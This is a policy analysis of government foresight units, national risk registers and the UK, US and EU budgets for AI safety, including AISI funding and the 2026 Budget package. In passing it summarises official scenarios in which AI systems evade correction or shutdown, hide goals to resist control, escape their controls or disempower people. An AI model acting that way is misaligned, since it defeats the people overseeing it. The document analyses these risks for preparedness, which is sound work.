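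GO-Science's foresight programme dates from 1993. The government's chief scientific adviser chooses its topics, partly by whether there is a clear customer within government, according to *Preparedness* (2024), part of the Bertelsmann Stiftung's Sustainable Governance Indicators, an expert assessment of governments. This makes the work more likely to be used, but also steers the programme towards problems that departments already recognise. Britain's long-term strategy units at the centre of government have been shorter-lived. Edward Heath's Central Policy Review Staff lasted from 1971 to 1983. Tony Blair's Strategy Unit, which looked up to 50 years ahead, closed in 2010 when the coalition took over.

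Policy Horizons Canada grew out of a research secretariat created in 1996 and became a foresight centre in 2010. It studies emerging issues and trains public servants, and a steering committee of the senior officials who run departments oversees its work. It began studying social trends when policymakers were interested mainly in the economy and national security, so it had analysis ready when they later took an interest in those trends.

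The United States had two well-known foresight bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the Strategic Futures Group, and closed both. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, under a board divided equally between the parties. The Strategic Futures Group was a team in the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. In recent years the group wrote *Global Trends*, a series the council began publishing in 1997. Editions came out roughly every four years, around the start of a presidential term, and most looked fifteen to twenty years ahead.

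### Why the United States closed its units

A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 by ending its funding. The office had cost about $22 million a year. Its critics argued that it duplicated the work of other congressional agencies and that its studies often arrived too late for the legislation they were meant to inform. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, but the office could not operate without a yearly appropriation.

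Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025, when she announced a reorganisation intended to shrink her office, ODNI, by nearly half. ODNI said in a fact sheet that the group had neglected its purpose and that officials hostile to the president had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

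A breach of analytic standards would be a good reason to rewrite a report, but ODNI gave no example of one, so outsiders can't judge that complaint. A conflict with the president's priorities would not be a good reason, because a twenty-year assessment is most useful when it draws attention to something the government isn't already worried about.

Former officials attributed the decision to the report's treatment of climate change, which they said had become an obstacle for an administration that supports fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever followed a political agenda and warned that the country might be less prepared without it. These critics served the previous administration,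 so they aren't neutral either. They do have a practical point, though, because intelligence staff spend months on each edition before a new president arrives, and a later administration could not restart the series immediately.

The same reorganisation shortened planning horizons elsewhere. ODNI told its advanced research agency to work on near-term gaps "rather than investing in long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". It also scaled back its biosecurity centre, saving about $29 million a year, arguing that action on global health fell well outside its core mission.

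Neither closure turned on whether past forecasts had come true. On pandemics, *Global Trends* had an impressive record.

### What they foresaw

The 2008 edition described a new, highly contagious respiratory disease that would probably emerge where many people live close to animals, such as China or Southeast Asia. It predicted that poor health monitoring in the country of origin would delay identification of the disease. The 2012 edition ranked a pandemic caused by an easily transmissible respiratory pathogen that killed or incapacitated more than 1% of its victims among the most disruptive possible events. The January 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced world travel. COVID-19 arrived three years earlier than in that scenario but otherwise closely matched the descriptions.

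British analysts were also early to study infectious diseases. In 2006 GO-Science's foresight programme published a large study of how these diseases might affect people, animals and plants over the following 10 to 25 years. It focused on how new technology could detect and identify outbreaks sooner.

| Body | Pandemics and biological threats | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1993: estimated that an anthrax attack on Washington could kill up to 3 million people | 1985: case study of AI as a field of research |
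| National Intelligence Council | 2008, 2012 and 2017: warnings of a respiratory pandemic | 2021: listed runaway AI among existential risks |
| UK Government Office for Science | 2006: study of infectious diseases | 2016: AI in decision-making; 2023: frontier AI, including existential risk |
| Finland's Committee for the Future and Government Report | Not the main theme of any Government Report from 2004 to 2018 | 2013: survey of 100 radical technologies; 2017–18: the future of work |
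| Policy Horizons Canada | Studied COVID-19 during the pandemic | 2024: listed "Artificial intelligence runs wild" among its top ten disruptions |

Singapore is missing from the table because much of its scenario work is internal, which makes individual warnings hard to date. Interviewees there told the School of International Futures that they believed earlier work on pandemics had helped the government prepare.

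The units were much later to address catastrophic AI risk. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a detailed case that AI could be catastrophic in 2014, but GO-Science's 2016 paper was mainly about productivity, public services and accountability for automated decisions, and the Finnish work was about economic opportunity and jobs. The National Intelligence Council's 2021 edition named runaway AI alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but only in a short passage on dangers that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. By the time a government foresight unit examined loss of control at length, in 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies were already publicly warning about it.

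This difference makes sense because pandemics had happened before, and governments already employed epidemiologists who could explain them to a foresight team. Few officials in 2016 had worked on advanced AI, and the experts disagreed. Foresight units that look for problems some part of government already wants analyzed will tend to identify pandemics before AI risks.

### Pandemic warnings and pandemic money

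Foresight practitioners told the School of International Futures that many exercises had warned of pandemics before 2020, but that governments had failed to act on the warnings or sustain attention to them. Budgets mostly support this account, although governments did spend on pandemics in bursts after frightening events.

The main US federal grant for state and local emergency preparedness began after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. It fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to about $675 million by 2019, before adjusting for inflation. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress provided about $6 billion over the following year. A strain of bird flu was then killing people in Asia, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown the consequences of being unprepared. During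 the 2009 flu pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile and never fully replaced them.

No comparable increase followed the *Global Trends* warnings of 2008, 2012 and 2017. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, removing a fifth of the risk of a COVID-scale pandemic could be worth $32 billion a year. The grant in 2019 was about 2% of that amount, though it was only one part of federal preparedness.

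Britain spent about £560 million on antiviral drugs for influenza between 2006 and 2013, and pandemic flu ranked near the top of its official risk lists. But the public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, under a single strategy that dated from 2011. Ministers had responded to a broad warning about new infections by buying drugs for the best-known one. The early detection that GO-Science emphasised would have been useful against any disease, but it was harder to buy than a stockpile.

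Singapore and Finland were better prepared for Covid-19, but much of that preparation came from experience of SARS and planning for war rather than from foresight units. Singapore lost 33 people to SARS in 2003 and later built a 330-bed national centre for infectious diseases, which opened in 2019. The School of International Futures reports that Singaporeans remembered SARS, or knew of it from others, and so could compare Covid-19 with it. Finland had a tradition of planning for war and blockade, and had kept a state reserve of masks and medical supplies since the Cold War, although many of the masks turned out to be old.

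Spending on pandemics therefore followed experience more closely than foresight. A foresight unit may still have helped officials spend the money sensibly once an outbreak had made it available, which is probably the best interpretation of Singapore's case. This would be valuable for AI too, provided the first serious incident is one a government can learn from.

### The frontier AI paper of 2023

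The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) is the clearest attempt by a foresight unit to address catastrophic risks from AI. Frontier AI was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The office carried out the research between April and September 2023, with contributions from more than 50 experts. Their estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

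On existential risk, the authors wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from systems that people failed to control, while many experts thought it very unlikely. They described three ways it might happen:

- a system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and can avoid correction or being switched off;
- competition leaves one company's model in control of several vital systems, which then fail together;
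- people hand over critical systems to AI step by step, until they depend on technology they don't understand and can't withdraw it.

The paper also expected future risks to include more severe versions of today's, so that work on present harms would help prepare for some of the later ones. It warned that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. This is convincing for fraud and cyberattacks, where the same defences work against both present and future threats. It is weaker for loss of control. The paper's safeguards for that danger include tripwires that shut a system down and ways to stop a model evading its limits, and it judged the underlying techniques poorly developed. Better checks for biased decisions would do little to advance those techniques.

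The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* presented the paper as one of three parts of a report. Another part was *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote for the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week.

The dates make it hard to credit the paper with the money:

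| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI; GO-Science begins its research |
| June | Rishi Sunak announces the summit |
| 25 October | Government publishes the paper |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute, which takes over from the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |

The first £100 million came before the paper, and the institute must have taken time to design. The success of ChatGPT and the warnings from AI researchers and company leaders in the spring of 2023 probably led to both the money and the paper. If so, political interest created the demand for foresight. The paper may still have mattered by giving ministers a respectable account of a danger that many people regarded as science fiction. The report it belonged to argued for more research into AI risk, which is a large part of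 the new institute's work. If the paper helped shape and justify the spending, that was useful, but a smaller achievement than prompting it.

The full version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has January 2024 on its cover, but DSIT did not publish it until 28 April 2025.

### How the AI scenarios have aged

The 2023 scenarios can now be partly tested. In "AI disappoints", the gloomiest of the five for investors, systems in 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. GO-Science's June 2026 update cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This progress contradicted the scenario within three years. Another scenario, in the version the UK government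 published, placed the breakthrough to autonomous agents in the late 2020s, but the update describes systems that already operate with high autonomy.

The new set covers a higher range of AI capability. In its slowest scenarios, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, and in its fastest it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. One of the five includes AI systems that "have concealed goals to resist control and gain influence", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. GO-Science also concluded that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm if governments did not intervene.

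The end date is still 2030, so the exercise now covers less than four years, down from seven. For AI, the foresight horizon extends only a little beyond the next British general election. Ministers can no longer leave these scenarios to distant successors, which removes one of the usual excuses for ignoring foresight.

GO-Science produced the update with AISI, which has money to spend on safety research and specialists who can supply evidence that a small foresight team could not gather by itself. Government foresight work has probably benefited more from the investment in AISI than it contributed to that investment.

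Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies. She does not name a policy that changed, which is a common omission in claims about foresight.

### The evidence on impact

The School of International Futures has produced one of the few broad comparisons of national foresight systems, and was open about the study's limits. It reviewed existing literature, interviewed people in eight countries and held a workshop with more than 30 foresight leaders. Interviewees said that policymakers valued foresight, but that it was much harder to show that a piece of foresight work had changed a policy. The study does not compare budgets before and after a warning.

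The study's scores for impact are subjective ratings that the researchers used to help choose countries from a list of 16 governments and the European Union, so they can't be treated as findings. Canada, Finland and Singapore got 5 out of 5, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States got 4, and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates got 3. The researchers chose mostly active systems, which left no group of countries without foresight for comparison. GO-Science, which commissioned the work, runs a foresight programme, and the School advises organisations on foresight, so both had some interest in a favourable answer.

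The units' own measures of success are no stronger. Policy Horizons Canada counts its continued existence, user feedback and the number of requests it receives. Survival is a poor measure, since ODNI's closure of the Strategic Futures Group did not make the group's warnings about pandemics any less accurate. The number of requests is a better measure, but officials may ask for a scenario workshop because it is interesting and then leave their budgets unchanged. The School also mentions that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries, but Singapore differs from them in so many ways that this is weak evidence that foresight helped.

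The 2024 edition of the Bertelsmann indicator covers 30 countries. According to the Sustainable Governance Indicators, experts score how far each central government can foster "strategic foresight and anticipatory innovation" in its own organisation, from 1 to 10, and regional coordinators then review and compare the scores. Denmark and Finland got 9, the UK 8, and Canada and the United States 7.

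The written assessments often fit the scores badly. Finland scored 9, although its assessment describes rigid planning, sporadic contact between foresight staff and ministries, and the loss of a research programme to budget cuts. Denmark also scored 9, largely because of its finance ministry's ten-year plans, which look more like fiscal planning than scanning for unfamiliar dangers. Sweden's assessment focuses on research councils' budgets and mentions a committee on technology and ethics that had closed in 2022 when the government changed. Because the indicator combines foresight with innovation, a country can score well for digital services while paying no attention to catastrophic risk. The British assessment is the most useful. It concludes that the UK has plenty of foresight activity but has trouble connecting it to routine decisions.

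The two sources also disagree about basic facts. The School of International Futures called Canada's foresight structure one of the most resilient. The Bertelsmann assessors wrote that little strategic foresight exists in Canada and that Policy Horizons was "more or less canceled in the mid-2000s". The School's chronology is more persuasive, because Policy Horizons took its present name only in 2010 and has published regularly since. The School also counted a central unit in New Zealand, while the Sustainable Governance Indicators record none. Small differences between countries' scores mean very little if experts can't agree on whether a unit exists.

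Expert ratings of capacity can also predict outcomes badly. The Global Health Security Index, an expert ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, placed the United States first and the United Kingdom second in October 2019. Both countries then had high death rates from COVID-19. The index measured plans, laboratories and laws but could not measure whether leaders would use them.

Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Estonia's parliamentary Foresight Centre returns to its old scenarios after some years and compares them with what happened. A government could do the same and also record what each responsible department spent on the danger in the three years before and after a report. It could also require ministers to reply in public within a fixed time, as the Dutch government does with the delta commissioner's proposals. These steps would quickly show where warnings had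 no effect, though they would not prove that foresight caused a budget to rise.

Most of these systems are weakest at influencing spending. The School's researchers found no finance ministry that used its powers to make a government look ahead when first deciding where to invest. That finding is hard to reconcile with their own description of Singapore's Strategic Foresight Unit, which the finance ministry created for a similar purpose. Singapore's design is the obvious model for a government that wants its AI scenarios to affect its AI spending, but neither the School nor the Bertelsmann assessors say whether the unit ever moved money between ministries' budgets.

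## How far ahead do national risk assessments look?

Ministers can ignore a foresight report, but a national risk assessment requires follow-up work. In Britain, each risk in the assessment has a lead department that must plan for it and make sure someone is ready to respond. The number of years the assessment covers strongly affects which risks are included and how high they rank.

### How the matrix works

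Britain's classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register, plot risks by likelihood and impact. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and score it from 1 to 5 on each. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets the likelihood bands at below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic, and the worst of seven kinds of harm, such as deaths or economic damage, determines the score.

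If an event has the same probability p every year, its chance of happening at least once in H years is:

1 − (1 − p)^H

A longer window raises the score of a growing risk much more than that of a steady one. Suppose one risk has a steady 0.09% chance of occurring each year, while another starts at 0.08% and grows by 30% a year, as it might if it depended on an improving technology.

| Danger | Chance over 2 years | Chance over 5 years | Chance over 15 years |
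|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.18% (band 1) | 0.45% (band 2) | 1.3% (band 3) |
| Growing | 0.18% (band 1) | 0.72% (band 2) | 12.6% (band 4) |

Officials looking only two years ahead could not tell these dangers apart. Rescoring them every year helps, but officials would still not put the growing danger in band 4 until year 14, which is too late for any defence that takes a decade to build.

Britain also assesses accidents and attacks over different time windows, which distorts how they compare on its risk grid. If a natural outbreak and a deliberate release each had a 0.4% chance of happening in a given year, the outbreak would be placed in likelihood band 3 and the release in band 2.

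The highest score on the impact scale is 5, which officials gave to the loss of drinking water in 2026. An event that killed most of the population could not score higher. Such an event may never be described at all, because the worst-case scenarios leave out highly unlikely extremes.

### The Lords' criticism of the two-year window

In 2021 the UK's national risk assessment looked only two years ahead for every risk. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee, examined that choice. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the unit that compiled the assessment, defended the short window, saying that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a shorter period. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

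The committee sided with Vallance. It argued that looking only two years ahead hid rare disasters, slow-building ones, and risks with a high "velocity", which can quickly go from unlikely to likely. It also doubted the scores, because uncertainty about likelihood could span a factor of ten or more, enough to move a risk by one or two bands. The committee wanted a five-year window with annual reassessment, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious risks.

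The mistake that mattered most in 2020 was underestimating how many people a new disease could kill, and looking further ahead would not have fixed it. The UK's 2017 register covered the next five years and gave emerging infectious diseases a likelihood score of four out of five. But its estimate was up to 100 deaths, because officials expected any very deadly pandemic to be influenza. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

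The UK Government accepted many of the report's recommendations. In the 2023 register it adopted the five-year window for non-malicious risks only, a change that Professional Security welcomed. It kept two years for attacks because it said malicious threats change much more quickly. Fast change is a good reason to reassess attacks often, but it doesn't justify a two-year window, which understates the fastest-growing threats the most. Lord Rees, a member of the committee, made a similar point about engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), and suggested planning "maybe 20 years ahead".

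The separate Chronic Risks Analysis encourages organisations to think through scenarios 20 or more years ahead. But the UK Government didn't score the 26 chronic risks for likelihood or impact, because it considered probabilistic methods less effective for these risks. Without scores, the chronic risks have no place in the ranking, so a minister can't use the two documents to see whether AI should come above or below flooding.

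### Where AI appears in the British documents

AI is one of the 26 chronic risks. It matters in the 95-entry 2026 register mainly because it could make listed emergencies worse. The guide explains that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. Departments have to show how chronic risks such as AI affect the emergencies they are responsible for. The register has new entries for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and the police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives each a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths.

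Neither the guide nor the AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis describes a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The chapter covers misuses and side effects of AI, including biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race between countries, and it notes that criminals or terrorists might use AI to design bioweapons. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the register, also concentrates on deepfakes and cyberattacks when it discusses AI.

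Loss of control does appear in a third document. When a parliamentarian asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include it, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that DSIT keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published DSIT's register. Outsiders can't tell whether the classified national assessment has such a scenario, because officials keep some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

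The length of the window alone no longer explains the omission. A five-year window starting in July 2026 would extend past 2030, the year covered by GO-Science's AI scenarios, which include systems that resist control. Classification may be part of the reason. An AI system that escaped its operators would be neither clearly an attack nor clearly an accident, so officials would first have to decide whether to assess the risk over two years or five. They would also have to estimate a probability that experts dispute, although they already have to guess the likelihood of many terrorist attacks.

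Pressure for a formal listing is growing. Two weeks after the register came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* that more than 125 British lawmakers backed such recognition for superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI organised the effort.

The best evidence that the time horizon can change AI's rank comes from a survey rather than a government. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "Adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years and, according to a digest by Atelier Horizons, fifth over ten. The Forum suggests that respondents either thought the danger was still distant or counted it under other risks, such as misinformation. The 25-place difference is large, although the ranking measures opinion and the category is much broader than loss of control.

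### The Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States

The Dutch government's national risk analysis of 2022 also scores likelihood over five years. It treats AI mainly as a development that could change other threats, including cyberattacks.

In its 2020 risk assessment, Switzerland's civil protection office expressed the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters as a frequency, such as once in 50 years, rather than as a probability within a fixed time window. The assessment covered 44 hazards, none of them AI. Using frequencies keeps rare events visible and works well for earthquakes and floods, which have long records. But a frequency assumes a steady rate, so it would understate a growing danger, as a short window does.

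Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, told the Lords committee that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland all use variations of his system for grouping risks by how governments need to manage them. One class, Pythia, covers dangers whose likelihood and size are both highly uncertain. Loss of control over AI would probably belong there, which would let officials plan for it without first agreeing on a probability.

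The United States has set the longest time window in law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on threats that could severely damage civilisation or cause human extinction, with expert estimates for the next 30 years. The first assessment, prepared by the research organisation RAND, came out in 2024 and covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It went beyond the misuse of AI to include human disempowerment as a possible outcome. The risk from AI was much harder to estimate than the risk from asteroids, which astronomers can count.

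The Act requires a new report only every ten years, which is very slow for AI. The 2024 assessment describes systems far weaker than today's, and the next isn't due until the 2030s. American intelligence agencies, however, publish a threat assessment every year. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that the March 2026 edition was the first with a dedicated section on technology, and interprets that section as mostly about competition between countries.

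| Assessment | How far ahead | How AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register, 2026 | Five years, or two for attacks | Makes other emergencies worse, especially cyberattacks |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | No fixed limit, and no scores | Own chapter, on misuse and side effects |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Five years | Mainly a development that changes other threats |
| Switzerland, 2020 | Frequencies for accidents and natural hazards | Not among the 44 hazards |
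| United States, under the 2022 Act | 30 years | One of six threats, including human disempowerment |

### What policymakers say about catastrophic risk

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology governance. Some were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and campaign groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020, before and during the pandemic.

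Interviewees widely doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a global catastrophe. One interviewee who had written AI policy did not know what the response to a major international AI crisis would be. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior adviser predicted that pandemic preparedness would follow the pattern of American homeland security, which changed only after September 11.

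Explanations for short-termism included incentives and lack of time. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies found it very hard to get steady funding year after year because budget-holders treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about the next thing. A longer assessment window would do little to help lawmakers who are that busy.

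Vocabulary was also a problem. A health security specialist described asking a treasury for "preparedness" money and being asked about the return on it, although budget officials have no standard definition of the word. Another interviewee said that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" might fit better with concepts they already use.

Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and did not try to generalise from so few people. They also did not compare the four institutions, so we can't tell from the interviews whether officials in Washington look further ahead than those in London. The interviewees gave their views on AI before ChatGPT came out, and officials may well take the subject more seriously now.

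### Does a listing change budgets?

Pandemic influenza had been in the top tier of Britain's national risk assessment since 2010, but in 2016 a large government exercise, Cygnus, concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. A participant told the Lords committee that the EU referendum and Brexit had left a "lack of will" to act on the lessons. The government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation, and another witness said that the government had implemented very little of it by the time COVID-19 emerged.

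Funding has since increased greatly. Defence Online (2026) reports about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Pandemics ranked near the top both before and after COVID-19, so their listing cannot explain the increase, and the disaster itself is a much better explanation.

AI is the opposite case. Britain has funded AISI since 2023, and according to Parallel Parliament, a DSIT minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute was researching loss of control. Yet the public guide to the register had no entry for that risk. Listing a risk therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for funding work on it.

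Defence Online expects the new cyber entries to speed up investment in protecting water, data and police systems. That is plausible, but the article is written for suppliers and cites no budget that changed because of an entry. The register can also change in response to earlier reductions in risk, as in 2026, when officials removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had already reduced its dependence on that gas.

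The link is weak partly because the register is too long to set priorities. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that the 2020 edition, with 38 risks, was not much of a guide to allocating resources. The 2026 edition has more than twice as many entries. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that even a minister for resilience could make a chancellor pay for something that wasn't happening. The committee proposed an independent office, under a government chief risk officer, to audit preparedness and publish its findings.

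Listing loss of control would still give departments outside DSIT a shared scenario to plan for, at very little cost. It would probably not bring much money unless somebody also changed the documents that allocate it. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described doing this in the US Congress. He persuaded a senior aide that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, a significant sum went to ethics research, although by the interviewee's account the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it.

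## Which AI risks do the UK, the US and the EU invest in?

Risk registers seldom affect spending, so budgets and statutes are better evidence of which risks governments take seriously. These cover very different periods in the UK, the US and the EU.

| | Next election for those in charge | How far ahead the AI safety budget runs |
|---|---|---|
| UK | By 15 August 2029 | To March 2030 |
| US | 7 November 2028 for the president; every two years for the House | One year at a time |
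| EU | June 2029 for the European Parliament | To December 2027, the end of a seven-year budget |

These horizons alone would predict that Britain funds the most safety research with no visible product, and the United States the least. This roughly holds for the public bodies that test AI models, but not for law. Only the EU has binding rules on catastrophic AI risk across its whole territory. Britain, which has set its safety budget furthest ahead, has no frontier AI law.

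### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took over from Rishi Sunak's £100 million taskforce in November 2023. Its *Fourth progress report*, in May 2024, counted more than 30 researchers in its technical team. AISI now employs over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test leading models before release, advise the British and allied governments, and research ways of keeping AI systems under control. AISI says it has also put more than £15 million into grants.

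When ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study AI-enabled crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Because ministers dropped some present harms and took on others, the institute's focus shifted more from social policy to security than from near to distant risks.

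The Spending Review of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025), then the science department, published the yearly figures: £66 million in 2025-26, then £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. A footnote describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". If inflation runs at 2%, the £60 million in 2029-30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million in 2025-26. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets six times the institute's £240 million over the same four years.

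This funding runs seven months past the latest possible election date, so it has the long fiscal horizon that advocates of safety research ask for. But it gave AISI a secure budget that did not grow, while the systems AISI tests were improving quickly.

DSIT also told readers to treat the plan's figures as a guide that might not match its final accounts, and kept the right to move money away from programmes that underspend. AISI could lose funding this way because it competes for staff with companies that pay far more, and it will underspend if it can't hire fast enough.

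The October 2026 Budget adds £120 million to AISI's four-year settlement, an increase of 50%. If the government spreads the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The settlement had lasted sixteen months before the chancellor increased it. Funding after March 2030 depends on later decisions. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves the government's longer-term plans to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review.

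### What the £500 million contains

The £120 million was part of a larger package. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced the first five items below. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported the last two on Budget day.

| Item | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Testing frontier models, research, technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Detecting biological threats with AI |
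| Other biosecurity | £65 million | Disease surveillance, and treatments for priority pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence using AI agents |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI systems that escape their intended controls |
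| Public-service cyber security | £24 million | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| **Total** | **£479 million** | |

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the Budget total as £500 million, which is probably this £479 million rounded up. It mentions funding for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but not for biosecurity. The £500 million almost certainly includes biosecurity, though, because the other items come to only £314 million.

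The same statement describes the £500 million as "on top of £200m at the last Spending Review". It is hard to tell what the £200 million covers, because the Spending Review gave AISI alone £240 million. The £200 million also dates from 2025, so the two figures don't amount to £700 million of new money for AI safety.

Several other large numbers circulate alongside these:

- Koopman's total of more than £700 million covers the Budget's support for British technology firms as well as security, including another £60 million for a fund that invests in AI companies.
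- DSIT, in its accounts for 2025-26, reports "up to £500 million" for the Sovereign AI Unit, which exists to build up British AI companies. It has nothing to do with the £500 million for security.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This is not public money, and it probably costs the companies much less than its face value.

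The £479 million divides almost evenly into thirds, with £160 million for AISI and the Agentic Security Unit, £165 million for biosecurity and £154 million for cyber defence. The share that goes to catastrophic risk is 33% if only the first group counts, 68% if biosecurity also counts, and 100% if defending hospitals and power stations against AI-assisted attack counts too.

Even the narrow third includes work that bears on harms already happening. AISI's website features a large study of how AI models persuade people. Another project measured how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking, a gap AISI now puts at four to seven months.

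The package sets aside no money for deepfake fraud or biased decisions. Police forces, courts and regulators deal with these out of general budgets that are not labelled as AI spending. The official AI risk budget therefore goes mostly to severe dangers, but a full count of what the British state spends on AI harms might show more spending on problems such as fraud and bias. There is no way to be sure without a count of the police hours spent on voice-cloning scams.

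The sums are small for a national budget. The Treasury says that the war in the Middle East has raised the government's debt interest by an average of £14 billion a year compared with the spring forecast. The whole package, which will take several years to spend, equals about thirteen days of that increase.

Five weeks after the Budget, hardly any of the money can have been spent. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield will depend more on execution than on technology. In April the UK Government (2026) promised a further £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, and a National Cyber Action Plan by the summer. Ministers now expect to publish the plan on 9 December, a delay that gives some reason for caution.

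Two earlier pilots that used frontier AI on the UK government's own systems helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### Britain's laws

British ministers have passed laws on present harms but mostly consulted about catastrophic ones. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan took credit for a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s, but on the most powerful systems he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026).

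Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but two and a half years later there is no such law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. Among the most serious are that the government has no legal right to examine a model, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody can order a company to stop. AISI is not a regulator, and it sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. The committee points out that companies don't have to act when AISI judges a system more dangerous than they do.

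Its remedies include targeted laws against known risks and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also calls for Britain to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international convention on AI safety in 2027.

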